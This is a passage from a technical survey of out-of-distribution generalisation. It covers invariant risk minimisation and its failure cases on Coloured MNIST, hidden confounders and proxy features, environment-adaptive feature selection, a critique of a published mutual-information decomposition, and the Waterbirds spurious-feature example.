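In the model where the label's noise variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the best weight on the cause alone is 1 in both, so a representation that keeps only the cause satisfies the invariance constraint. A representation that keeps both the cause and the effect violates it, because the best weight on the effect changes with the noise variance. A representation that discards both features also satisfies the constraint when the label has the same mean in every environment, but its risk is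 higher.

Solving one optimisation problem inside another is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty in practice. They make $\Phi(X)$ the prediction itself, multiply it by a fixed number $w = 1$, and measure whether changing that number would reduce the risk in each environment:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

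If the derivative is zero in every environment, scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss in any of them. Under squared loss, the derivative is $-2\,E_e[\Phi(X)(Y - \Phi(X))]$, so the penalty is zero when the average product of prediction and error is zero. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM, and increasing $\lambda$ trades more training accuracy for invariance.

### Coloured MNIST

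Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Coloured MNIST, the digit benchmark mentioned earlier, to test the method. They made the data in three steps:

1. Give digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25, so that a digit's shape predicts the final label correctly 75% of the time.
3. Colour the image red or green according to the final label, but use the wrong colour with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

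Colour therefore matches the label in 80% and 90% of the training images, but in only 10% of the test images.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mostly on colour, the stronger predictor in training. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. IRM used this difference to identify colour as unstable, and its test accuracy came within about six points of that of a model trained without colour.

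The results vary between implementations. When Zheng and Teng repeated the test, ERM scored 28.3% in the test environment, and two versions of IRM scored 15.2% and 42.8%. When they raised the wrong-colour rate in the second training environment from 0.2 to 0.5, ERM's test accuracy rose to 49.5%, and the two versions of IRM reached 57.4% and 50.1%. ERM also became less sensitive to colour. Swapping the colours of images from the environment with a wrong-colour rate of 0.1 changed its accuracy by 32.7 points, down from 54.7.

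For ERM, this is again an effect of the average rate. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled images. With 0.1 and 0.5, it matches in 70%, so shape becomes the better predictor. Because ERM ignores the environment labels, two environments that both had a rate of 0.3 would give it the same pooled distribution as the 0.1 and 0.5 pair. IRM needs the rates to differ, since two identical environments contain no evidence that colour is unstable.

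### When enforced invariance has an advantage

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples ERM and IRM need. Its bounds are for a finite class of $|\mathcal{H}|$ predictors and a failure probability $\delta$. $L$ and $L'$ are limits on the loss and its gradient, $\nu$ is the acceptable excess risk, and $\epsilon$ is how far IRM may violate its constraint.

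| Setting | Method | Sufficient number of examples | Approaches the best predictor for new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2\lvert\mathcal{H}\rvert}{\delta}$ | yes |
| Covariate shift | IRM | the larger of $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4\lvert\mathcal{H}\rvert}{\delta}$ and $\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$ | yes |
| Hidden common causes or effects of the label | ERM | $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2\lvert\mathcal{H}\rvert}{\delta}$ | no |
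| Hidden common causes or effects of the label | IRM | $\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2\lvert\mathcal{H}\rvert}{\delta}$ | yes |

Under covariate shift, $E[Y \mid X]$ is the same in every environment, so ERM's target already satisfies IRM's constraint. For a large class of predictors, the sample sizes that suffice for the two methods are nearly equal. With a million predictors and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term for IRM is only 4% larger than for ERM. These sample sizes may not be necessary, but they give no reason to prefer IRM.

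When some features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it, ERM converges to a predictor that uses those features, however much data it has. IRM comes within about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the predictor that uses only the stable features. This guarantee holds for linear and polynomial models, and it requires the number of training environments to grow as $n^p$ for $n$ features and a polynomial of degree $p$.

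To check the theory, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues built three more versions of Coloured MNIST. In the covariate-shift version, they left the labels unflipped and created the colour correlation by selecting which coloured images to keep. ERM and IRM performed similarly on it. In the confounded version, colour depended on whether a label had been flipped, not on the label itself. IRM's test error was 0.45 and ERM's was 0.7, but random guessing would give 0.5. IRM also beat ERM on the original version and on a mixture of the original and confounded versions.

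### Too few environments

Even with unlimited examples, IRM needs enough environments to expose every unstable feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which the label's relation to some hidden features is fixed, while its relation to $d_e$ others changes between environments. If the observed data are a linear function of all these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, its solution relies on unstable features.

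With only two training hospitals, IRM can accept a feature that fails at a new one. Suppose the stable feature is the earlier symptom score, which classifies 84.1% of patients correctly. Among sick patients, two unstable scores have means of 3 and 1 at one hospital and 1 and 3 at the other. Each has variance 1, and the signs of the means are reversed among healthy patients. The sum of the two scores has mean 4 and variance 2 among sick patients at both hospitals. It therefore passes IRM's test and classifies 99.8% of patients correctly. At a new hospital where the means among sick patients are $-3$ and $-1$, it would misclassify 99.8% of patients. Adding a third training hospital with means of 2 and 1 would make the sum fail the test, because its mean there would be 3.

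Arjovsky and colleagues' own guarantee also requires many environments. For $d$ observed features and a linear representation of rank $r$, it needs more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different environments, so ten features and a rank of five would require more than seven. In their experiments, two were often enough. Coloured MNIST is a favourable case, since it has only one unstable attribute and two training environments.

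Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result for non-linear functions. A predictor can almost minimise IRM's penalised objective and behave like the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, yet match the ERM predictor on nearly all the data from an environment far enough from the training ones. If the unstable features' relation to the label reverses in that environment, the predictor's accuracy there is close to zero. This is possible because the penalty constrains the predictor only where there are training data, and a flexible model can behave differently elsewhere.

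This shows that IRM's objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the example relies on environments that barely overlap. The same weaknesses affect related methods, including V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between environments.

### Predictors that pass the penalty without being invariant

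Kamath and colleagues found a problem that does not depend on the number of environments. They reduced Coloured MNIST to a label and two binary features. The label $Y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $X_1$ (shape) equals $Y$ but has its sign flipped with probability $\alpha$, and $X_2$ (colour) equals $Y$ but has its sign flipped with probability $\beta_e$ in environment $e$. The loss is half the squared error.

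With the original benchmark's flip rates, the full IRM objective and the practical version both select the predictor that uses only shape. Kamath and colleagues then set $\alpha = 0.1$, with $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $0.25$ in the two training environments and $0.9$ in the test environment.

| Predictor | Prediction for $X_1 = 1, X_2 = 1$ | Prediction for $X_1 = 1, X_2 = -1$ | Training losses | Test loss |
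|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a scalar $w$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version was worse than ERM in the test environment because its condition, $E_e[\Phi(X)(Y - \Phi(X))] = 0$, lets errors cancel. When $\beta_e = 0.2$ and shape and colour both indicate a label of 1, the true mean of $Y$ is 0.946 and the prediction is too high, at 0.956. When shape indicates 1 and colour indicates $-1$, the true mean is 0.385 and the prediction is too low, at 0.294. The second error is larger but occurs less often, so the two cancel exactly. They also cancel at $\beta_e = 0.25$.

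More environments of this kind would not help, because for a fixed predictor the expected product of prediction and error is linear in $\beta_e$. If it is zero at two flip rates, it is zero at all of them. The predictor therefore satisfies the condition even in the test environment, where it predicts badly. Its training loss is also lower than that of full IRM, so minimising the practical objective selects it instead.

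Full IRM chooses the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues show that an invariant predictor's loss can differ between environments, so this choice may not be the best one for new environments. The invariance constraint is also fragile in finite samples, because a predictor that is exactly invariant across the underlying distributions will rarely be so in the data.

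### Proposed repairs

The invariance constraint can fail to exclude unstable features when the stable features determine the label completely. If every digit's shape gave its label without error, a classifier that used shape and a little colour could still classify every training image correctly. It would be optimal in every environment, so the constraint would allow it. To address this, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, add an information bottleneck, a constraint that favours representations containing less information. They prove that it fixes important failures of this type and keeps IRM's successes in tasks where the stable features are only partly informative. They also prove that linear classification requires much stronger limits on the possible shifts than linear regression does, whatever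 the method.

IRM keeps the expected label at a given prediction the same across environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes a method, MRI, that reverses this condition by keeping the expected prediction the same at a given label. On one version of Coloured MNIST, IRM's test loss was 0.69 with either of two optimisation methods. That is $\log 2$, the log loss of always predicting a probability of one half, which suggests that the penalty had driven the model towards a constant prediction. MRI's loss was 0.64 to 0.66, ERM's was 1.44 and a reference model's was 0.58. On a second version, MRI's loss was 0.29 to 0.40, compared with 0.47 to 0.69 for IRM.

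MRI's condition resembles the one that Veitch and colleagues derived for anti-causal tasks, and it has a similar limitation. If the mix of digit shapes within a label changes between environments, a sound predictor's average output for that label can change too.

All these methods require a record of which environment each example came from. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) requires only the order in which the training data were collected. It trains a representation that predicts the label but in which a shift detector can't find any change over time. The detector works like a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The gambler's capital stays small if the hypothesis is true and tends to grow quickly if the distribution changes, so the training objective penalises the capital. For shifts in the effects of the label,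 the detector compares only examples with the same label.

Majumdar tested this method on Coloured MNIST with a wrong-colour rate of 0.1 in the first half of the training data and 0.4 in the second. Its test accuracy was close to that of IRM, which was given the point where the rate changed. In a simpler task with two numerical features, the unstable feature's flip rate rose smoothly from 0 to 0.3, so IRM had no separate environments to use. The method's accuracy was nearly 75%, the maximum for a classifier that ignores that feature, while ERM's accuracy fell sharply when the correlation reversed.

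Enforcing invariance fails if the training data do not vary in the ways that matter later. A robot trained with tables that differ only in their shades of blue and green may react badly to a red one. A weak detector can also miss a change in the data. In other cases, an invariant prediction rule exists, but no useful representation looks stable over time. For example, if the share of smokers rises while a hospital collects its data, smoking status reveals the change even if its relation to disease stays constant.

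### What label noise adds

In Coloured MNIST, colour adds information about the label beyond what shape provides only because 25% of the labels are flipped. Without the flips, shape would determine the label, so $p(y \mid x)$ would be the same in every environment. The task would then be covariate shift, and ERM with enough data would learn to use shape. In the linear model, the pooled weight on the effect also increases with the label's noise. The weight is $a/(a+b+V)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the noise variances of the label and the effect.

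*Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) analyses a second effect of label noise, which arises when data is limited, in linear models with more parameters than examples. Such a model can fit the general pattern with either stable or spurious features and memorise the exceptions. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorised example makes the weights larger.

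Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the true label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is then flipped at random. A model that uses the stable features must memorise $\eta n$ examples. A model that uses the spurious feature must memorise the examples where exactly one of two things happened: the feature disagreed with the true label, or the label was flipped. The difference is

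$$n\big[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta) + \gamma\eta\big] - n\eta = n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.99$, a model that uses the stable features instead of the spurious one has ten fewer examples to memorise if there is no noise, but only five fewer if a quarter of the labels are wrong. Noise can therefore lead the model to rely on the spurious feature if the stable pattern needs larger weights. More data increases this difference in memorised examples, and in Qiao and Low's simulations it also reduced the errors.

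IRM's penalty discourages memorisation. When the model becomes too confident about one example, the penalty reverses the direction of the gradient and lowers that confidence. Qiao and Low varied the share of flipped labels on Coloured MNIST. ERM was competitive when almost no labels were flipped but fell behind IRM and V-REx as the share rose. After long training with 25% of labels flipped, ERM had memorised the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx largely had not.

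On real images, however, neither method clearly beat ERM, even with added label noise. Qiao and Low suggest that pre-trained models need less training and so memorise less, and that real spurious features may be harder to learn than colour. The training environments may also have been too similar. In two of the image datasets, the strength of the spurious correlation differed by less than two percentage points between them, compared with ten in Coloured MNIST.

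## Unobserved causes: why non-causal features can help in new environments

The flipped labels in Coloured MNIST are random by design, but in most real data, much of what looks like label noise comes from unrecorded causes. Non-causal features can carry information about these causes. The worst-case argument for using only causal features assumes that the data include every cause.

Write $C$ for the observed causes and $U$ for an unobserved one. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show what happens to a model of $Y$ given $C$ in environment $e$:

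$$P_e(Y \mid C) = \int P(Y \mid C, u)\, P_e(u \mid C)\, du$$

The first factor under the integral is the label's mechanism, which is the same in every environment. The second is the distribution of the hidden cause among people with the same observed causes, which can differ between environments. If people with the same education and smoking history carry more genetic risk in one state than in another, more of them have diabetes there, although diabetes arises in the same way in both states. A model restricted to observed causes is then less accurate than it could be, and the relation between those causes and the label also changes between environments. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant et al., 2025) writes $P(Y \mid X)$ as the same kind of average, so a model that assumes covariate shift can fail here.

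### What a proxy is worth under different shifts

Zuo and Wang's main example has a hidden cause $C_1$, an observed cause $C_2$ and a feature $X$ that affects nothing:

$$Y := C_1 + C_2 + U_Y, \qquad X := C_1 - C_2 + U_X$$

All four independent terms have mean zero and variance 1. A model that uses only $C_2$ predicts $C_2$ and misses $C_1 + U_Y$, so its expected squared error is 2. Adding $X$ helps because $X + C_2 = C_1 + U_X$, a noisy measurement of the hidden cause. The best estimate of $C_1$ is half of that sum, so

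$$E[Y \mid C_2, X] = C_2 + \tfrac12(X + C_2) = \tfrac32 C_2 + \tfrac12 X$$

The error falls to 1.5. It would be 1 if $C_1$ were observed. Suppose both models learned these weights in undisturbed data and then met a new environment:

| Change in the new environment | Error with $C_2$ only | Error with $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2$ | $1.5$ |
| Extra noise in $C_2$ | $2$ | $1.5$ |
| Mean of $C_1$ moves by $\delta$ | $2 + \delta^2$ | $1.5 + \delta^2/4$ |
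| Noise of variance $d^2$ added to $X$ | $2$ | $1.5 + d^2/4$ |

Only the last change can make the proxy harmful, and it does so once $d^2$ exceeds 2. A shift in the hidden cause makes the proxy more useful. At $\delta = 2$ the error is 6 without the proxy and 2.5 with it, because $X$ moves with $C_1$ and the model that uses $X$ captures half of the change.

Varied training data make the proxy safer to use, as they do for effects of the label. If the training environments add noise to $X$ with an average variance of 2, the pooled weight on $X$ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the break-even point rises from $d^2 = 2$ to $d^2 = 6$.

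Neither model is invariant when the mean $\mu$ of $C_1$ varies, because $E[Y \mid C_2] = C_2 + \mu$ and $E[Y \mid C_2, X] = (3C_2 + X + \mu)/2$ both depend on $\mu$. A method that requires an invariant feature set therefore finds none, and if it predicts the average label instead, it does worse than a model that uses $C_2$ alone.

Stable sets can still exist when some variables are hidden if the environment disturbs only observed features, but there may be several such sets. In one of Xiang's graphs, the label causes $X_4$, $X_4$ and $X_3$ share a hidden cause, $X_3$ and $X_2$ share another, and the environment disturbs $X_2$. Excluding either $X_2$ or $X_4$ blocks the disturbance. The two choices lead to different stable sets, and neither contains the other, so the graph alone does not determine which predicts better.

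### When the hidden cause also affects an observed one

In Zuo and Wang's example, the hidden cause is independent of the observed one. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, study hidden confounding shift, a change in the distribution of an unobserved variable that affects both the features and the label. One of their simulations uses

$$X := 0.3\,U + U_X, \qquad Y := X - 2U + U_Y$$

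The mean of $U$ is $-2$ or $2$ in the training environments and $0$ or $4$ in the test environments. Let $U$ and the noise terms each have variance 1 within each environment. The slope of $Y$ on $X$ is then 0.45 within every environment but $-1.07$ in the pooled training data. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

The causal effect is 1, so the pooled slope has the wrong sign, but the pooled model can still predict better than a model that uses the causal coefficient. When the mean of $U$ is 4, the pooled model's squared error is about 38, compared with 69 for the causal model. When the mean is 0, the errors are 7.2 and 5, respectively. The pooled model has the lower error once the mean is more than about 1 away from its training average, because its negative slope captures some of the influence of $U$.

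A better remedy is to give the model the average of $X$ in each environment as an extra feature. The model can then infer the mean of $U$, and its error falls to 4.7 in both test environments. Reddy and colleagues likewise found that adding summary statistics of $X$ recovered the positive relation, and that adding a direct proxy for $U$ improved predictions further.

### Choosing features from unlabelled data

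Zuo and Wang use such summaries to decide which features to trust. In their main example, with weights learned from undisturbed data and no shift in the mean of $C_1$, dropping $X$ improves prediction exactly when the variance of $X$ exceeds the variance of $C_2$ by more than 4. This difference is normally 2, and measuring it requires no labels. Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), learns rules of this kind from data. It needs labelled data from several training environments, a list of candidate feature sets and a batch of unlabelled examples from the new environment, but it does not require knowledge of which features are causes.

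1. Fit one predictor for each candidate feature set on the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Measure each predictor's error in each training environment.
4. Train a selector that takes a summary and assigns weights to the predictors, so that the weighted error is as low as possible on average.
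5. In the new environment, compute the summary and use the predictor with the largest weight, or a weighted average of all of them.

For tables with too many columns to list feature sets, a second version learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature.

The guarantee for the first version treats environments as independent draws from one distribution. With $m$ training environments of $n$ examples each, and squared losses no larger than $B$, the selector's expected error exceeds that of the best available selector by at most

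$$4r_m + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}} + 2a_n + \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $r_m$ measures how flexible the method is, $a_n$ is the error in estimating each predictor's risk, and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall from imperfect optimisation. The bound is loose. With 60 environments and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is about $0.32B$, nearly a third of the largest possible loss. It also says nothing about how good the best available selector is, which depends on whether the summaries reveal the shift.

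Zuo and Wang simulated the main example with 60 test environments, 20 for each of the three shifts. The reference setting also had 20 training environments per shift.

| Training conditions | EACS | $C_2$ only | $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Summary contains only the spread of $C_2$ | 2.36 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| No disturbances in training | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
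| 5 environments per shift, very noisy labels | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.49 |

Always using the proxy $X$ accounts for most of the improvement over the causal model. It lowers the reference error by 1.09, and choosing when to use $X$ lowers the error by another 0.18. With few environments and noisy labels, however, always using $X$ was better than choosing when to use it.

A more flexible alternative lets every coefficient vary with the summary. It beat EACS in the reference setting, with an error of 1.81, but adding eight irrelevant features raised its error to 3.02, while EACS's error stayed at 2.15. It also extrapolated badly, with an error of 3.45 when there were no disturbances in training.

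The first application to real data predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. from temperature, feels-like temperature, humidity and wind speed, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Mean squared error was 33.8 for EACS, 35.1 for least squares on all four features and 30.4 for the flexible alternative. Invariant causal prediction uses only features common to every invariant set it finds. It found no invariant set, so it predicted a constant, with an error of 47.4.

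The second predicts log income from census records, with 50 US states and Puerto Rico as environments. EACS had an error of 0.6140 and least squares 0.6165, a difference much smaller than the variation between test folds (about 0.02). When the flexible alternative used a fixed summary instead of a learned one, its average error rose to 1.18, mainly because its error in Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.78 for least squares.

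Neither application directly tests the claim about proxies, because neither includes a model restricted to known causes. Bicycle rentals do not affect the weather, so none of the four weather features is an effect of the label. But temperature may be both a cause of cycling and a proxy for the time of day, which is not one of the model's inputs.

### Shifts that look the same without labels

Summaries can guide the choice only if harmful and harmless shifts affect the features differently. In the main example, suppose noise of variance 6 is added to either the hidden cause $C_1$ or the proxy $X$. Both changes raise the variance of $X$ from 3 to 9 and leave its covariance with $C_2$ at $-1$. Since the variables are Gaussian, the unlabelled data have the same distribution in both environments.

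| Where the noise enters | Error with $C_2$ only | Error with $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause $C_1$ | 8 | 3 |
| Proxy $X$ | 2 | 3 |

No rule based on unlabelled features can choose correctly in both cases. Shifting the mean of $C_1$ or of $X$ creates the same ambiguity, and Zuo and Wang confirmed in simulations that EACS cannot match the better model under both shifts.

In this example, an analyst who cannot tell whether the proxy or the hidden cause has been disturbed does better to keep $X$, because wrongly dropping it adds 5 to the loss and wrongly keeping it adds only 1. Dropping $X$ could be better if the analyst had good reason to think that the proxy was much more likely to be disturbed than the hidden cause, for instance because the measuring instrument was new.

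Zuo and Wang's general condition for linear models is that any two shifts with the same effect on the features' means and covariances also have the same effect on the label's mean and its covariance with the features. Unlabelled data then determine which feature set is best.

### Does hidden confounding explain why all features do well?

Both papers set out to explain the 16-task study by Nastl and Hardt, in which models with all features did better in new environments than models with causal features only. Reddy and colleagues base their explanation on mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $\phi$ be the model's representation of the features, $\hat Y$ its prediction and $E$ the environment. They split the information that the prediction contains about the label into six terms:

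$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y \mid E) - \tfrac12 I(\phi;E \mid Y) + \tfrac12 I(Y;E) + \tfrac12 I(\phi;E) - \tfrac12 I(Y;E \mid \phi) - I(\phi;Y \mid \hat Y)$$

The first term, conditional informativeness, is the information the representation contains about the label within environments. The last term, the residual, is the information in the representation that the prediction does not use. The middle four terms measure how much the features and the label differ between environments. One of these, $I(Y;E \mid \phi)$, measures concept shift.

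This decomposition is correct. Reddy and colleagues then argue in their Proposition 4.2 that the four middle terms cancel if a hidden variable affects both features and label, and the features either all cause the label or all result from it. That would leave

$$I(Y;\hat Y) = I(\phi;Y \mid E) - I(\phi;Y \mid \hat Y)$$

From this they conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment and not only invariant ones.

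The cancellation does not hold in general. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to write the total information that $\phi$ and $Y$ contain about the environment:

$$I(Y;E) + I(\phi;E \mid Y) = I(\phi;E) + I(Y;E \mid \phi)$$

For features that cause the label, the proof relies on two inequalities, $I(\phi;E \mid Y) \ge I(\phi;E)$ and $I(Y;E) \ge I(Y;E \mid \phi)$. Adding them gives $I(\phi;E \mid Y) + I(Y;E) \ge I(\phi;E) + I(Y;E \mid \phi)$. By the chain rule, the two sides are equal, so both inequalities can hold only as equalities. For features that result from the label, the proof reverses both inequalities, and they too can hold only as equalities. The causal graph shows which dependences can exist, but not which of two is larger.

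The proposition fails in a small example with two hospitals of equal size, where $U = 1$ at the first and $U = 0$ at the second. Let $X := U$ and $Y := X \times U$, so that $U$ affects both variables and $X$ affects $Y$. A model that predicts $\hat Y = X$ is always right, so $I(Y;\hat Y)$ is 1 bit. Within each hospital, $X$ and $Y$ are constant, so conditional informativeness and the residual are both zero. The proposition therefore gives 0 bits instead of 1. Adding a little noise to each equation would barely change these values.

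Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues repeat the inequalities and the result in *When Shifts Happen*, the slides for the 2026 conference version. In a follow-up, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues propose that boosting methods such as XGBoost cope well with hidden confounding because they implicitly find stable environments. The slides for the follow-up quote the same equation, so any step that needs it to hold in general has the same gap.

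### The estimates and the accuracy figures

Reddy and colleagues also estimated the four shift terms on eight TableShift datasets. They found that all four were significantly above zero and that concept shift was the largest in every dataset. The chain rule allows each concept-shift value to be checked against the other three estimates.

| Dataset | Reported concept shift | Value implied by the other three terms |
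|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public coverage | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Seven of the eight reported values are impossible. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information (0.69 in natural units), so learning the environment cannot remove more than one bit of uncertainty about the label. The estimation method may be at fault, since estimators designed for continuous variables can be inaccurate with a binary label. If the other three estimates are right, concept shift is the largest term in only three datasets.

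Even correct estimates would not show that hidden confounding is the cause. A screening campaign that coincides with a change in the population's smoking habits can shift all four quantities without any hidden common cause. Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest candidate confounders, and its suggestions for the food-stamp task included state assistance policies. Such a policy could count as a hidden cause or as a change in the label equation, and the data look the same either way.

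The accuracy results do not depend on the information estimates. In their May 2025 preprint, Reddy and colleagues report the following average out-of-domain accuracies, in per cent, for three nested groups of features. "Arguably causal" features include the clear causes, features whose influence on the label is plausible but unconfirmed, and features that may both influence the label and be influenced by it. Group DRO trains a model to do well in the training environment where it performs worst.

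| Model | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

XGBoost gains 6.8 points from the arguably causal features and only 0.3 from the remaining features. Adding the remaining features slightly reduces accuracy for three of the other four models. Much of the benefit may therefore come from real causes that the strictest selection left out, and less from proxies or effects.

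The low scores for IRM are weak evidence against invariance. They average over five random hyperparameter settings. Even after tuning, IRM's in-domain accuracy on the diabetes task was 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points between runs. Always predicting the more common class would score at least 50%, so some of those runs failed to train.

Reddy and colleagues also conclude that adding an informative proxy always reduces concept shift when, as in their graph, the environment acts only through the hidden variable. That condition matters. In Zuo and Wang's example, when noise enters $X$ and nothing else changes, the relation between $Y$ and $C_2$ is stable, and adding $X$ creates concept shift where there was none. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, which follow their graph, test error fell as they added up to 20 proxies.

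### Relearning an unstable feature without labels

EACS can drop a feature that has become misleading, but a feature whose relation to the label has reversed is still informative if the model is adjusted for the reversal. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows how to relearn such a relation from unlabelled data. The method requires a stable feature $X_S$, for which $P(Y \mid X_S)$ is the same in every environment, and an unstable feature $X_U$ that is independent of $X_S$ among examples with the same label in the same environment. The stable feature must also predict the label at least slightly in the new environment.

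The method uses the stable feature to generate provisional labels, or pseudo-labels. For each unlabelled example, draw $\hat Y$ as 1 with probability $P(Y=1 \mid X_S)$ and 0 otherwise, then train a model to predict $\hat Y$ from $X_U$. Let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the pseudo-labels' accuracies on the two classes, which one can estimate without true labels. Because errors in the pseudo-labels are unrelated to $X_U$ once the label is known, a simple correction removes their effect:

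$$P(Y=1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat Y=1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

In one of their simulations, the classes are equally common and the stable feature matches the label 75% of the time. The unstable feature matches it only 10% of the time in the test environment. The pseudo-labels are right with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. Among examples where the unstable feature indicates 1, 40% get a pseudo-label of 1. The correction turns this into $(0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.1$, the true probability that the label is 1 in this group. The last step adds the log-odds from the two features and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, to avoid counting that frequency twice.

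The best possible accuracy here is 90%. The method reached 89.2%, compared with 74.9% for IRM and 9.9% for ERM. Training on IRM's pseudo-labels without the correction did not improve accuracy. On Coloured MNIST, the method scored 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled test data.

Gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, the method was best or tied for best in three of the four test environments. On sketches it scored 71.8%, against 65.4% for ERM, but its stable predictor alone scored 69.7%. On Camelyon17, a medical image dataset, all methods performed similarly after tuning.

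The independence condition holds for a cause and an effect of the label if the cause influences the effect only through the label. It normally fails for a proxy of a hidden cause, because the label is then a collider between the observed and hidden causes. Some violations may do little harm. In a second simulation, the stable feature directly influenced the unstable one, and the method still reached 88.6%.

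$P(Y \mid X_S)$ can also be unstable. It changes under label shift if $X_S$ is a symptom, and under a shift in a hidden cause if $X_S$ is an observed cause. In both cases, the pseudo-labels start from the wrong probabilities.

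## How neural network training changes which features are used

In the examples so far, ERM used a spurious feature because it added information about the label. Neural networks also rely on spurious features that add no information. Suppose a core feature, one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, determines the label completely. Then $p(y \mid x)$ depends only on the core feature, and ERM's ideal solution needs no other feature. But many predictors can fit a finite training set without error, and they can disagree on new data. The predictor that training produces depends on the sample, the network and the training procedure.

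The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of images showing a landbird or a waterbird against land or water. The label is the type of bird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the smallest of the four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, has only 56 images. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 image network on these data with ERM. Its average accuracy was 98.1% with the groups weighted as in the training data, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest for any of the four groups, was 74.9%.

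### A max-margin classifier with one core and one spurious feature

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that the background's correlation with the label is not enough on its own to explain why the network uses it. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, let the core feature $x_c$ equal $y$, and let the spurious feature $x_s$ equal $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$.

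When a linear classifier can fit the training data without error, gradient descent on log loss moves towards the max-margin classifier. This is the one with the smallest weights (measured by $w_c^2 + w_s^2$) for which every training example satisfies $y(w_c x_c + w_s x_s) \ge 1$. Here there are two conditions:

$$w_c + w_s \ge 1 \quad \text{(majority, } x_s = y\text{)}, \qquad w_c - w_s \ge 1 \quad \text{(minority, } x_s = -y\text{)}$$

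Adding the margin constraints gives $w_c \ge 1$, so the smallest weights that satisfy them are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. This solution does not depend on the correlation $p$, so the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight even if only one example in a thousand belongs to the minority.

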